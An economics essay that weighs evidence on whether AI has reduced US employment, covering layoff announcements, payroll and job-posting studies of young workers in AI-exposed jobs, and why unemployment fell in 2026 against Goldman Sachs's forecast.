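Amazon's job cuts show how hard it is to tell whether AI caused a layoff. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company expected to reduce its corporate workforce as AI made it more efficient. In October Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts, which Jassy attributed to "culture" and to layers of management built up during years of rapid growth. In January 2026 it announced another 16,000. An analyst could attribute all 30,000 cuts to AI or none of them, depending on which of Jassy's statements they relied on.

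Job cuts made in anticipation of AI are real losses, and AI is partly responsible for them. But they are weak evidence of what the technology can do. If AI turns out not to be able to do the work, the company may have to hire people again. A four-year plan like Procter & Gamble's is partly a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

The totals also suggest that employers may be blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, up 160% from the same period of 2025, while announced cuts outside government fell by more than a fifth. If AI were adding to the usual layoffs, the total should have risen, unless the usual layoffs fell for an unrelated reason, such as a strong economy. The evidence is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

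Three months before the February warning, the Goldman economists who wrote it, Manuel Abecasis and Pierfrancesco Mei, examined a sharp rise in announced job cuts in October 2025. Their *There are Growing Signs of Weakness in the US Job Market* (2025) found no clear evidence that AI had directly motivated most of the increase. They also suspected that Challenger had partly double-counted a large round of warehouse layoffs.

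A useful test is whether the company can name the work that AI has taken over. If it can't, its plan "looks a lot like plain cost cutting", as Human Resources Director put it. An insurer that says AI now handles routine windscreen claims has given a reason that someone could check, unlike one that says it is "reorganising for an AI future".

### Why the count can be too low

Companies rarely announce a decision not to hire, so Challenger's count would normally miss a firm that shrinks by leaving jobs unfilled. It would also miss most small firms, which can let a few people go without a public announcement.

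Some large layoffs may involve AI even when they aren't counted as AI-related. Abecasis and Mei found that most companies described their cuts as streamlining or restructuring, and sometimes said new technology had made this possible. In the technology industry, about half of the discussions of layoffs on earnings calls in the previous two quarters also mentioned AI. Companies also became more likely to discuss layoffs after their managers had brought up AI and staffing several times. These mentions don't prove that AI caused the layoffs, but the order of events is consistent with AI having influenced them.

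The reasons employers give for job cuts can be badly misleading. In 2025 employers blamed tariffs for 7,908 cuts and AI for 54,836. Taken literally, those figures mean AI destroyed about seven times as many jobs as tariffs did. Sceptics would reject that conclusion because they think tariffs mainly stopped companies from hiring. But the same could be true of AI, so it is inconsistent to treat the low AI count as evidence that AI has had little effect while dismissing the even lower count for tariffs.

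So the count is a poor measure of AI's effect and could be too high or too low. It does show that AI-related layoffs are not yet a large share of all layoffs, because otherwise employers would have to be concealing AI's role in most of their cuts. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, also said the labour data did not show AI replacing workers on a mass scale. Neither point rules out a modest effect on hiring.

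### What employers and bankers expect

In the autumn of 2025, Goldman surveyed more than 100 of its own investment bankers about the companies they advise. The bankers reported that 11% of their clients were cutting jobs because of AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs*). The share was 31% among technology, media and communications companies. Of the bankers surveyed, 47% said clients were using AI mainly to raise productivity and revenue, and only a fifth said clients were using it mostly to cut costs.

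These answers are second-hand. A banker who arranges a company's mergers and share sales hears what its top executives are planning, but may not know how many departing employees the accounts department has stopped replacing. Goldman's clients are also mostly large companies, which are more likely than a typical employer to have adopted AI early, so the 11% is probably too high for American business as a whole.

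The bankers expected much larger effects later. They predicted that their clients would cut headcount by 4% within a year and 11% within three years, and by 14% at financial companies. An 11% cut by every US employer would eliminate roughly 17 million jobs, more than Goldman expects AI to displace in a decade. The first year ended in October 2026 without a wave of layoffs, although clients could have cut 4% mostly by not replacing people who left.

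Surveys of employers show a similar gap between plans and actions. Zillman reported in February 2026 that about 40% of employers expected to reduce their workforce where AI could automate tasks. In 2025, companies had named AI in only 4.5% of the cuts they announced. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of employers, however many jobs each expects to cut, and the second is a share of job cuts. Still, many more companies clearly expected AI to reduce their staff than said it already had. Sceptics can point out that companies often overestimate what a new technology will do for them, though people more worried about AI can reply that executives are describing decisions they will make themselves.

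### When AI takes the budget

Most of the sceptics' arguments concern whether AI can do people's work, but companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI. In April 2026, Lichtenberg reported Andy Challenger as saying that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". A software company might cut ten marketing jobs to pay for computing power, even if it uses no AI for marketing.

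AI-related investment is large enough to matter. Goldman expects it to exceed $1 trillion across companies worldwide in 2026. Amazon alone planned to invest more than $200 billion, 60% more than in 2025, and was looking for savings wherever possible.

But job cuts can't pay for much of this spending. If Amazon's 30,000 job cuts each saved $250,000 a year, including benefits, the total would be $7.5 billion, about a tenth of the $75 billion increase in its investment. A profitable company can also borrow, so it need not cut employees who bring in more than they cost. The cuts make more sense as a way to reassure investors that the company is controlling its costs. Amazon's shares initially fell when it announced its spending plans.

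Smaller companies have less room to borrow, so a large bill for AI software could affect their hiring more directly.

This kind of job loss would be hard to detect with Goldman's methods, because a company short of money may cut the jobs it can most easily do without, whether or not AI could do them. It is also easier to reverse. If companies spent less on AI, they could afford to fill those jobs again, because the work would still require people.

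## Did AI cause the fall in employment in exposed jobs?

Employers' announcements are a poor guide to what AI has done to jobs, so economists have looked for its effects in payrolls, job advertisements and unemployment claims. Most find that young people in exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, have fared badly since 2022, but they disagree about why.

Besides being exposed to AI, most of these occupations are desk jobs, many require a degree, and people can often do them from home. Many of the employers are in technology, finance and professional services, which the pandemic and the later rise in interest rates affected differently from hospitals or restaurants. Anything that hurt those employers after 2022 would have reduced employment in exposed jobs, even without ChatGPT. Economists call this problem confounding, which means that another factor is correlated with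 the supposed cause and also affects the outcome.

### How higher interest rates can look like AI

A hypothetical town has 1,000 exposed jobs, such as bookkeeping and copywriting, and 1,000 unexposed jobs, such as cleaning and cooking. AI has no effect on any of them. Interest rates rise just as ChatGPT appears, and companies that borrow heavily cut 15% of all their jobs, while other employers cut none.

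| | Companies that borrow heavily | Other employers | All jobs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 800 → 680 | 200 → 200 | 1,000 → 880 | −12% |
| Unexposed jobs | 200 → 170 | 800 → 800 | 1,000 → 970 | −3% |

Across all companies, exposed jobs did 9 percentage points worse than unexposed jobs after ChatGPT's release. But among companies that borrow heavily, employment in both fell by 15%. Without this second comparison, which controls for interest rates, an economist may blame AI for the overall gap.

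Controlling for interest rates works only if the economist knows which jobs are sensitive to them. If the firms that borrowed heavily had mostly employed builders instead of copywriters, the same rise in rates would have hidden a real effect of AI.

### The Stanford payroll data

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow the same employers every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these employers have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The economists divide occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI.

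From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The published estimate of the gap rose from 13% in August 2025 to 16% in November and 19% in August 2026, but the gap grew more slowly than this rise implies. The first two estimates come from a model that adjusts for what was happening at each company, while the 19% is a simple comparison. On the simple comparison, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it widened by 4 points in 11 months.

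Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, and in 2022 a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. The missing jobs among these young workers therefore come to about 1% of all jobs in the sample. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

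Young people also weren't leaving exposed jobs at a higher rate. Separations, which include layoffs and resignations, fell in all types of jobs, and they fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as elsewhere. The gap opened because employers hired fewer newcomers into exposed jobs.

One result links the fall more directly to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, which separates requests to take over a task from requests for help with it. Among the youngest workers, employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in the measure of takeover requests. Their employment did not fall in jobs where people mostly asked for help, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly in those jobs. Higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. But the pattern doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, because work that is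 easy to hand to an AI may also be easy to hand to a contractor abroad.

### Two checks that weaken the result

The Stanford economists call their findings descriptive, not causal, and two of their checks show why. When they control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 points to 9. In a sample that includes more recently observed employers, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant.

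Controlling for education correctly removes a cause unrelated to AI if employers were disappointed by graduates whose studies the pandemic had disrupted. But if AI is especially good at the textbook knowledge that universities teach, the control removes part of AI's own effect. Even among occupations with few graduates, the exposed ones did worse, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

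The other check compares ADP's sample with the whole country, using the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was about 2 points in the survey and 13 in the ADP sample. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP sample. The two sources differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster.

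Some of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey. ADP's sample also contains few employers with fewer than ten workers, so it would miss young people who found exposed jobs at start-ups. The 19% reasonably describes ADP's mostly larger employers, but applying it to all young Americans would be a mistake.

### The decline that began before ChatGPT

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the decline began before companies started using AI, too early for AI to have caused it. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but other researchers can check their data. They examined more than 238 million US job postings and found that postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March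 2022.

They also doubt that companies could have adopted AI quickly enough to cause the decline. Nearly half of the fall in employment that the Stanford study found among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT Enterprise, which offered companies assurances about data security, until that August. For AI to explain the early losses, employers across the country would have had to reorganise their work around an unreliable new chatbot within about six months.

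*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found similar timing in unemployment insurance claims. Workers in exposed occupations are normally much less likely to claim than others. That gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023–2025. The risk of unemployment in the most exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's launch, when it should have risen if AI were the cause.

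But claims data miss most people who have never had a job, because they usually can't claim unemployment insurance. If AI keeps newcomers from being hired without causing layoffs, as the Stanford data suggest, claims would barely change.

Frank and colleagues analysed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to study graduates. In the months before ChatGPT's release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had. They were also getting fewer well-paid jobs, which suggests a broad problem for graduates rather than one specific to AI.

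The researchers then used university syllabi to estimate how much of each graduate's coursework covered tasks that AI can do. After ChatGPT's launch, graduates with more of this coursework found jobs faster. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had made their skills worthless, but the effect was small and may reflect which students chose those courses.

*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, adds a third result of this kind by comparing postings for more and less exposed occupations. The two groups were already diverging before 2022, and the gap stopped growing after 2023, whereas an AI effect should have made them diverge only after ChatGPT's release. Postings for junior and senior roles within exposed occupations also moved in parallel, as Iscenko and Curto Millet had found. However, postings are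 an imperfect measure of hiring, because one advertisement can lead to several hires or to none.

The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen conceded part of this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* in February 2026. After they adjusted for what was happening at each company, the decline became notable only in 2024. They thought that earlier declines were at least partly due to other causes.

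| What researchers measured | When exposed jobs began to do worse |
|---|---|
| Job postings, in the Liberty Street Economics analysis | Before 2022 |
| Unemployment claims (Frank and colleagues) | Early 2022 |
| Job postings (Iscenko and Curto Millet) | Spring 2022 |
| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | After November 2022 |
| The same, compared within companies (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 2024 |

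These dates are compatible because employers first advertise fewer jobs, and employment falls later, as people leave and nobody replaces them. A plausible reading is that something other than AI started the decline in 2022 and AI added to it from about 2024, when companies had better tools and more time to use them.

### Do interest rates explain the rest?

When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model, exposure to AI appeared to have a large and highly significant effect on unemployment after ChatGPT's launch. The effect was no longer significant when they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

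This is less decisive than it looks, because the months of high interest rates are almost the same as the months after ChatGPT's launch. From the launch until the claims data end in October 2025, the Federal Reserve's main rate stayed at roughly 4% or more, well above its level in the earlier years of the data. This makes it very hard for any statistical model to separate the effects of AI from those of high interest rates.

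Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead examined which occupations are sensitive to interest rates. Using estimates by the economist Gregor Zens and co-authors, they found that exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive than others, partly because construction is highly sensitive and barely exposed to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity left the 18-point gap almost unchanged.

Iscenko and Curto Millet draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same research by Zens, which found that interest rate rises hit workers in easily automated jobs especially hard. They add that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider those industries among the most sensitive to the cost of capital.

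Zens's estimates can't settle this because they use data from before 2020 and mainly capture how interest rates affect the production of goods. They may therefore miss much of the effect of interest rates on technology companies in 2022.

The Stanford economists' better argument is that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, even after interest rates had begun to fall. They also argue that a return to normal after the pandemic should have ended by late 2022, when exposed jobs had lost the gains they made relative to other jobs in 2020.

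A single drop in hiring can produce a gap that widens for years. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that the youngest age group depends entirely on new hires, while older groups also gain workers as younger ones age into them. In their example, an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and stops hiring for a year without laying anyone off. It loses a quarter of its 22- to 25-year-olds, while every other age group stays the same size.

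A smaller but lasting drop works more slowly. Take an occupation that hires 100 people a year, all aged 22, and so has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. Hiring falls to 80 a year and stays there:

| Years after the drop | Workers aged 22–25 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0% |
| 1 | 380 | −5% |
| 2 | 360 | −10% |
| 3 | 340 | −15% |
| 4 and later | 320 | −20% |

A drop in hiring in spring 2022 would therefore not have its full effect until spring 2026. In reality, some people join at 24 and others leave at 23, so the adjustment should be faster than in the table. The recent widening of the gap is therefore some evidence that hiring fell further. If the gap is still growing in late 2027, a one-off shock in 2022 will no longer explain it well.

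This arithmetic explains why a hiring slowdown hurts young workers most, but not why employers slowed hiring more in exposed occupations. The cause could be interest rates, AI or both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, which people don't all start at 22.

### Comparing workers at the same company

The adjustment that moved the start of the decline to 2024 compares exposed and less exposed young workers at the same company in the same month. If higher interest rates lead a company to cut all its hiring by a fifth, both groups shrink and the cut doesn't affect the comparison, but a difference remains if the company cuts only the exposed jobs.

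This deals with the invented town's problem even if we don't know which companies are sensitive to interest rates. But it can't remove the effect of a shock that hits only some jobs within a company. From 2022, for example, a change in US tax law made companies spread their deductions for software development over five years, which made programmers more expensive to employ but not salespeople. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same gap after leaving out technology companies and computer occupations, so the tax change is probably not the main cause.

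The within-company evidence has weakened since February. In the August update, the estimates still pointed to an employment decline in the two most exposed fifths, but their precision varied with the sample. They were also more sensitive to changes in data preparation than the simple comparison was.

Remote work is another possible cause, because managers may be reluctant to take on beginners they can't train in person. The economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. The Stanford economists followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data and found that the link remained. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings instead of payroll data.

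### The choice of exposure score

Iscenko and Curto Millet, Frank and colleagues, and the Stanford economists disagree about timing because they look at different data (postings, claims and payrolls). Their exposure scores do not explain the disagreement, since all three rely mainly on the same ones. The Stanford economists also tried five other scores, and with each one, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10–13%.

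Exposure also differs from actual use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Workers in exposed occupations were much more likely to use generative AI, but the share of all workers using it ranged across countries from under 3% to about 25%. Education and how much say employees had in workplace decisions also affected use.

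If a score wrongly labels some jobs as exposed to AI, the estimated effect will usually be too small, because the "exposed" group includes many people whose employers don't use AI.

Fixed scores also miss changes in the jobs themselves. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) scored each of 9.4 million US job postings by the tasks it listed. Average exposure fell from 2023. About half of the fall came from employers advertising different kinds of jobs, and about 40% from changes to the tasks within the same kind of job. An advertisement for a marketing assistant in 2025 might ask for less copywriting and more client meetings than one in 2022. The occupation could keep all its workers even if AI had taken over much of their former work.

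### Employers that use AI and employers that don't

A more direct test is whether hiring fell more at employers that adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) ran this test in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and employment.

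They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. If employment grew by 3% after ChatGPT's launch both at workplaces that encourage chatbots and at other workplaces, the estimated effect is zero, even if the first group was larger or paid better all along. Young workers in exposed Danish occupations had lost ground, much as in the United States, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere. Humlum and Vestergaard also ruled out an average effect of more than 2% on the earnings or hours of workers who used chatbots.

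This is good evidence against the simplest story, in which a company buys AI and stops hiring juniors. It has three limitations:

- The data end in December 2024, in the year when the decline within American companies was only beginning to show. AI systems have since become far better at doing long pieces of work on their own.
- About 40% of workers had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so the comparison group was using AI too.
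- Jobs can disappear at companies that don't adopt. If a translation agency with AI takes half of a rival's customers, the rival cuts staff and AI appears to be good for employment.

In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board studied more than a million US companies between September 2023 and November 2025. They counted a company as an AI adopter if it had previously advertised for people with AI skills. Adopters did not go on to post fewer jobs. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that AI raised postings only slightly in 2025, by about 0.1% or less. Industries where more businesses reported using AI did not post fewer jobs either.

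Liu and Webber counted all of a company's postings together. A bank that advertised for ten fewer junior analysts and ten more AI engineers would show no change, so their result is weak evidence about beginners.

*Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports the results of an August 2026 New York Fed survey of employers in New York and northern New Jersey. Of the service companies using AI, 4% had laid people off because of it in the past six months, up from 1% a year earlier. About 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 13% had hired more. The two hiring shares are nearly equal, but they count companies, not jobs, so a bank that hires 500 fewer graduates counts the same as a design studio that hires one more person.

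Two other American studies track junior employment at companies that adopted AI, and they reach opposite results. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the résumés of 65 million workers and counts a company as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its business. From 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other companies. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses records of what 21,559 companies spent on AI. After adoption, the biggest spenders increased their total employment by about 10% and their entry-level employment by 12%.

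The two studies' results may differ because they define adopters differently. A company that recruits specialists to build AI into its operations is probably reorganising its work, whereas a company with a large AI bill may be a start-up that is growing quickly and spending more on everything. In both studies, the companies chose whether to adopt AI, so confounding is again a problem, though in a different form.

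Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. This is consistent with AI reducing employment, but those states may also have more of the technology companies that over-hired during the pandemic.

### What this means for Goldman's estimate

The researchers agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. None has found mass displacement so far, and the Stanford economists accept that AI did not cause all of the decline among young workers. Frank and colleagues do not rule out that AI had an effect in a few states, including California and Washington, or after the period their data cover. It is still unclear how much AI has contributed to the decline since about 2024.

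Goldman's estimates of monthly job losses mostly cover 2025 and 2026, so the fall in job postings in 2022 is a weaker objection to them than to studies that measure from ChatGPT's launch. Other shocks in 2025 and 2026 matter more. Federal job cuts, for instance, removed many administrative posts in 2025. If Elsie Peng's regression did not account for them, it could have attributed some of those losses to AI.

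Goldman's comparisons with trend are easier to challenge because they depend on the starting point. In the Stanford data, the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic. They have since lost about 30 points measured from the mid-2020 peak, or about 17 measured from late 2022. A trend line that includes the pandemic gain will show a much larger shortfall, and an economist could wrongly attribute the difference to AI.

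The Stanford data also provide a rough check on Goldman's figures. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 2 percentage points less than overall employment between November 2022 and June 2026. If those occupations accounted for a fifth of the country's roughly 160 million payroll jobs, the shortfall would be about 640,000 jobs, or 15,000 a month. Because the growth rates are rounded, the monthly shortfall could be anywhere from about 7,000 to 22,000.

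Peng's estimate of 16,000 a month is in the middle of that range, but the range covers the whole shortfall in exposed jobs, whatever its causes. Peng's figure would therefore be about right if AI explained nearly all of the shortfall, or if AI's effect was larger in the past year than before. Pierfrancesco Mei's estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 a month for 2025 would fit if AI explained a smaller share. If education explained half of the shortfall, as it does half of the Stanford gap among young workers, about 7,500 jobs a month would be left, which is in the middle of Mei's range. Because ADP's employers aren't typical of the country, this comparison supports little more than the order of magnitude of the estimates.

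The Stanford results do support Peng's decision to score substitution and augmentation separately, because employment changed differently in the two kinds of job.

### What data would settle it

Frank and colleagues want records of which companies actually use AI, linked to records of whom they employ. The Stanford economists can't link them because ADP's data do not identify the employers. A Danish study did link them, but its published results stop at the end of 2024. Repeating it with data for 2025 and 2026 would be one of the quickest ways to learn whether more capable AI has changed the result.

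Linked records still wouldn't show why some companies adopted AI and others didn't. The best evidence would come from adoption unrelated to a company's prospects. Suppose an accounting software supplier gave an AI bookkeeper to a random half of its customers in January and to the rest in July. If the first group hired fewer junior bookkeepers than the second before July, AI would be the likely reason. The experiment would still miss jobs lost at competitors, and six months may be too short for companies to reorganise.

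The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they use AI, and it holds payroll records that include workers' ages. Linking the two could show whether businesses hire fewer young people after they adopt AI. But the payroll records don't include occupations, so the linked data couldn't show whether businesses were hiring fewer programmers or fewer receptionists.

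## Why unemployment fell in 2026 when Goldman had forecast a rise

In February, Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei forecast that the US unemployment rate would rise from 4.3% in January to 4.5% by the end of 2026. By November it had fallen to 4.0%, the lowest since January 2025. The December figure comes out on 8 January, and the rate would have to rise by half a percentage point in one month to meet the forecast.

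The monthly figures below are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as compiled in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who are in the labour force.

| 2026 | Change in payroll jobs | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | +160,000 | 4.3% | 62.1% |
| February | −156,000 | 4.4% | 62.0% |
| March | +214,000 | 4.3% | 61.9% |
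| April | +148,000 | 4.3% | 61.8% |
| May | +63,000 | 4.3% | 61.8% |
| June | +31,000 | 4.2% | 61.5% |
| July | −10,000 | 4.1% | 61.4% |
| August | +186,000 | 4.1% | 61.6% |
| September | +3,000 | 4.2% | 61.8% |
| October | +144,000 | 4.1% | 61.9% |
| November | −6,000 | 4.0% | 61.8% |

Payroll employment grew by an average of 71,000 jobs a month, nearly five times the 2025 average, though Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) called the growth lacklustre.

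The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics called payrolls "essentially unchanged". That description is fair because the margin of error for a monthly change is about 122,000 jobs either way, according to the Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026).

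The Bureau also cut its estimate of September's job gain from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000. In *A weakening labor market*, Gould took the report as a sign of weakness. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, Berger (2026) saw ordinary monthly noise and expected unemployment to keep falling into early 2027.

### An error too large to blame on AI

If unemployment had been 4.5% in November, about 7.7 million people would have been out of work. The actual number was 6.9 million, so the forecast was too high by roughly 800,000 people, or about 80,000 a month over the ten months since January.

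Overestimating job losses from AI can explain at most a quarter of Goldman's error of 800,000 unemployed people. Goldman's highest published figure for 2026 was Lee Coppersmith's base case, in which AI would remove 20,000 jobs a month before any offsetting gains. If AI actually removed no jobs in 2026, and each expected loss would have left one more person unemployed, the overestimate would account for 200,000 people. The rest of the error must have come from other parts of the forecast, such as how many jobs the economy would create for other reasons and how many people would be looking for work.

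The published accounts of Mei's note don't give its assumptions about job growth or the labour force, so it is unclear which assumption was further off.

### Few hires and few layoffs

Employers hired 5.365 million people in October, or 3.4% of payrolls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). That was 104,000 fewer than in September. But the change in the number of jobs depends on the difference between hires and departures. An economy with 5.4 million hires and 5.3 million departures in a month gains 100,000 jobs, as many as one with 7 million hires and 6.9 million departures, although it is harder to get a job in the first.

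Very few people were losing their jobs. Layoffs in September were 1% of payrolls, and Lichtenberg reported that new claims for unemployment insurance averaged 195,000 a week over the four weeks to 7 November, the lowest average on record. In the last of those weeks there were 200,000 claims, down from 228,000 a year earlier. That is about 120,000 fewer claims a month, several times any of Goldman's estimates of monthly job losses from AI.

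In a market like this, people with jobs are fairly safe, but unemployed people may wait a long time to find work. In October, 45% of unemployed people had lost a job or finished a temporary one, and another 44% were looking for their first job or returning to the labour force. If AI mainly reduced hiring, it would affect this second group, but so would a hiring slowdown with any other cause.

### How few jobs the economy now needs

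Break-even job growth is the monthly job growth that keeps the unemployment rate steady. If the labour force grows by 200,000 a month and unemployment is 4%, employment has to grow by 192,000 a month to keep the rate there. If the labour force isn't growing, break-even growth is zero, and even a small gain in jobs lowers the rate.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, collected several estimates of break-even growth. Economists at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that it peaked at about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023, fell to about 10,000 by July 2025, and averaged slightly below zero for the rest of that year. Bank of America's researchers estimated about 20,000, and Oxford Economics about 50,000.

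The table applies each estimate to the 617,000 payroll jobs that employers added between January and November 2026, assuming that unemployment falls by one person for each job above break-even and rises by one person for each job below it.

| Estimate of break-even growth | Jobs a month | Implied change in the unemployment rate, January to November |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas Fed, 2023 peak | 250,000 | +1.1 points |
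| Oxford Economics, August 2026 | 50,000 | −0.1 points |
| Bank of America, 2026 | 20,000 | −0.2 points |
| Dallas Fed, August–December 2025 | −3,000 | −0.4 points |

The unemployment rate fell by 0.3 points, which implies that break-even job growth was about 10,000 a month. If the labour force had grown as fast as it did in 2023, unemployment would have risen above 5% with the same number of new jobs, and Mei's forecast would have been too low.

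Break-even growth has fallen mainly because of immigration and ageing. The Dallas Fed's economists estimated that unauthorised immigrants leaving outnumbered those arriving by about 55,000 a month in the second half of 2025. More Americans are also reaching retirement age. Oxford Economics expects break-even growth to reach zero in 2027 and to be slightly negative in 2028.

Low break-even growth explains why 71,000 jobs a month was enough to lower unemployment, but not why unemployment rose in 2025 and fell in 2026. The Dallas Fed estimates that break-even growth was already close to zero in the second half of 2025, yet unemployment rose from 4.0% in January to 4.4% in December that year. The bigger change between the two years was that employers added more jobs in 2026.

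Employers' demand for workers, like the supply, was probably weak in 2026, and AI may be one of the reasons, along with tariffs and interest rates. Some economists argue instead that the economy has run out of available workers. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the November jobs report "awesomely strong" because so few people were left to hire (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). But if employers were competing for scarce workers, pay should be rising faster. Growth in hourly pay slowed from 3.7% in January to 3.0% in November, when inflation was 3.7%.

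### The missing million

Rainey also reported that the labour force had shrunk by 1 million over the year, and said that unemployment had fallen in November for the wrong reason. Rainey was right about that one month. The number of unemployed people fell by 200,000, but employment rose by only 22,000, and the labour force shrank by the other 178,000.

If the same thing had happened all year, the official rate could be hiding a lot of unemployment. Suppose that the missing million had all stayed in the labour force and had all been looking for work:

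*(6.9 million + 1 million) ÷ (170.5 million + 1 million) = 4.6%*

That is slightly above Goldman's forecast. But it is an upper bound, and the true figure is probably much lower.

Most of the million people who appeared to leave the labour force between November 2025 and November 2026 did not leave it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) weights its household survey to match the Census Bureau's population estimates, and in January 2026 it adopted new estimates with fewer men aged 25 to 54, most of whom work, and more women over 65, most of whom don't. According to the BLS's *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026), the change lowered the measured labour force by 1.4 million and left the unemployment rate the same. The BLS did not revise its official figures for 2025, so the figures for the two Novembers are based on different population estimates. Without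 the change, the labour force would have grown by about 400,000.

A fairer calculation starts in January 2026, after the new estimates came in. Since then the participation rate has fallen from 62.1% to 61.8%, which is roughly 830,000 people in an adult population of about 276 million. If all of them had been unemployed, the November rate would have been 4.5%, as Goldman forecast. A defender of the bank could argue that it was right about the shortage of jobs and failed only to foresee how many people would stop looking for work.

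For that to be true, almost all of the 830,000 would have to want a job. Many probably don't, because participation falls as a population ages even if nobody's behaviour changes. If, for example, 84% of people under 65 and 20% of older people are in the labour force, an increase in the older group's share of adults from 22% to 22.5% lowers the overall participation rate by 0.3 points without adding any hidden unemployment.

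Lower immigration also reduces participation, because 66.5% of foreign-born adults are in the labour force, compared with 61.0% of those born in the United States. But only 3.2% of immigrants in the labour force were unemployed in October. If the labour force had contained a million more immigrants, with 3.2% of them unemployed and the rest in additional jobs, the national rate would still have been 4.0%. The immigrants' own spending would have created some of those jobs.

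Hidden unemployment consists only of people who want a job but have stopped looking. In October, 6.0 million people outside the labour force wanted a job, about the same as in June. Of these, 448,000 had stopped looking because they believed there was no work for them. Counting them as unemployed would raise October's rate from 4.1% to 4.4%. But there are some such discouraged workers even in good years. They could explain the fall in the official rate only if their number had grown, and there were already 441,000 in August.

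The figures for July to October also fit poorly with the idea that people left the labour force because there were no jobs. The labour force grew by 1.6 million in those three months, and employment grew by 1.4 million. If none of the people entering had found work, the unemployment rate would have risen by almost a full percentage point, but it was 4.1% in both July and October. Household survey figures are noisy, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

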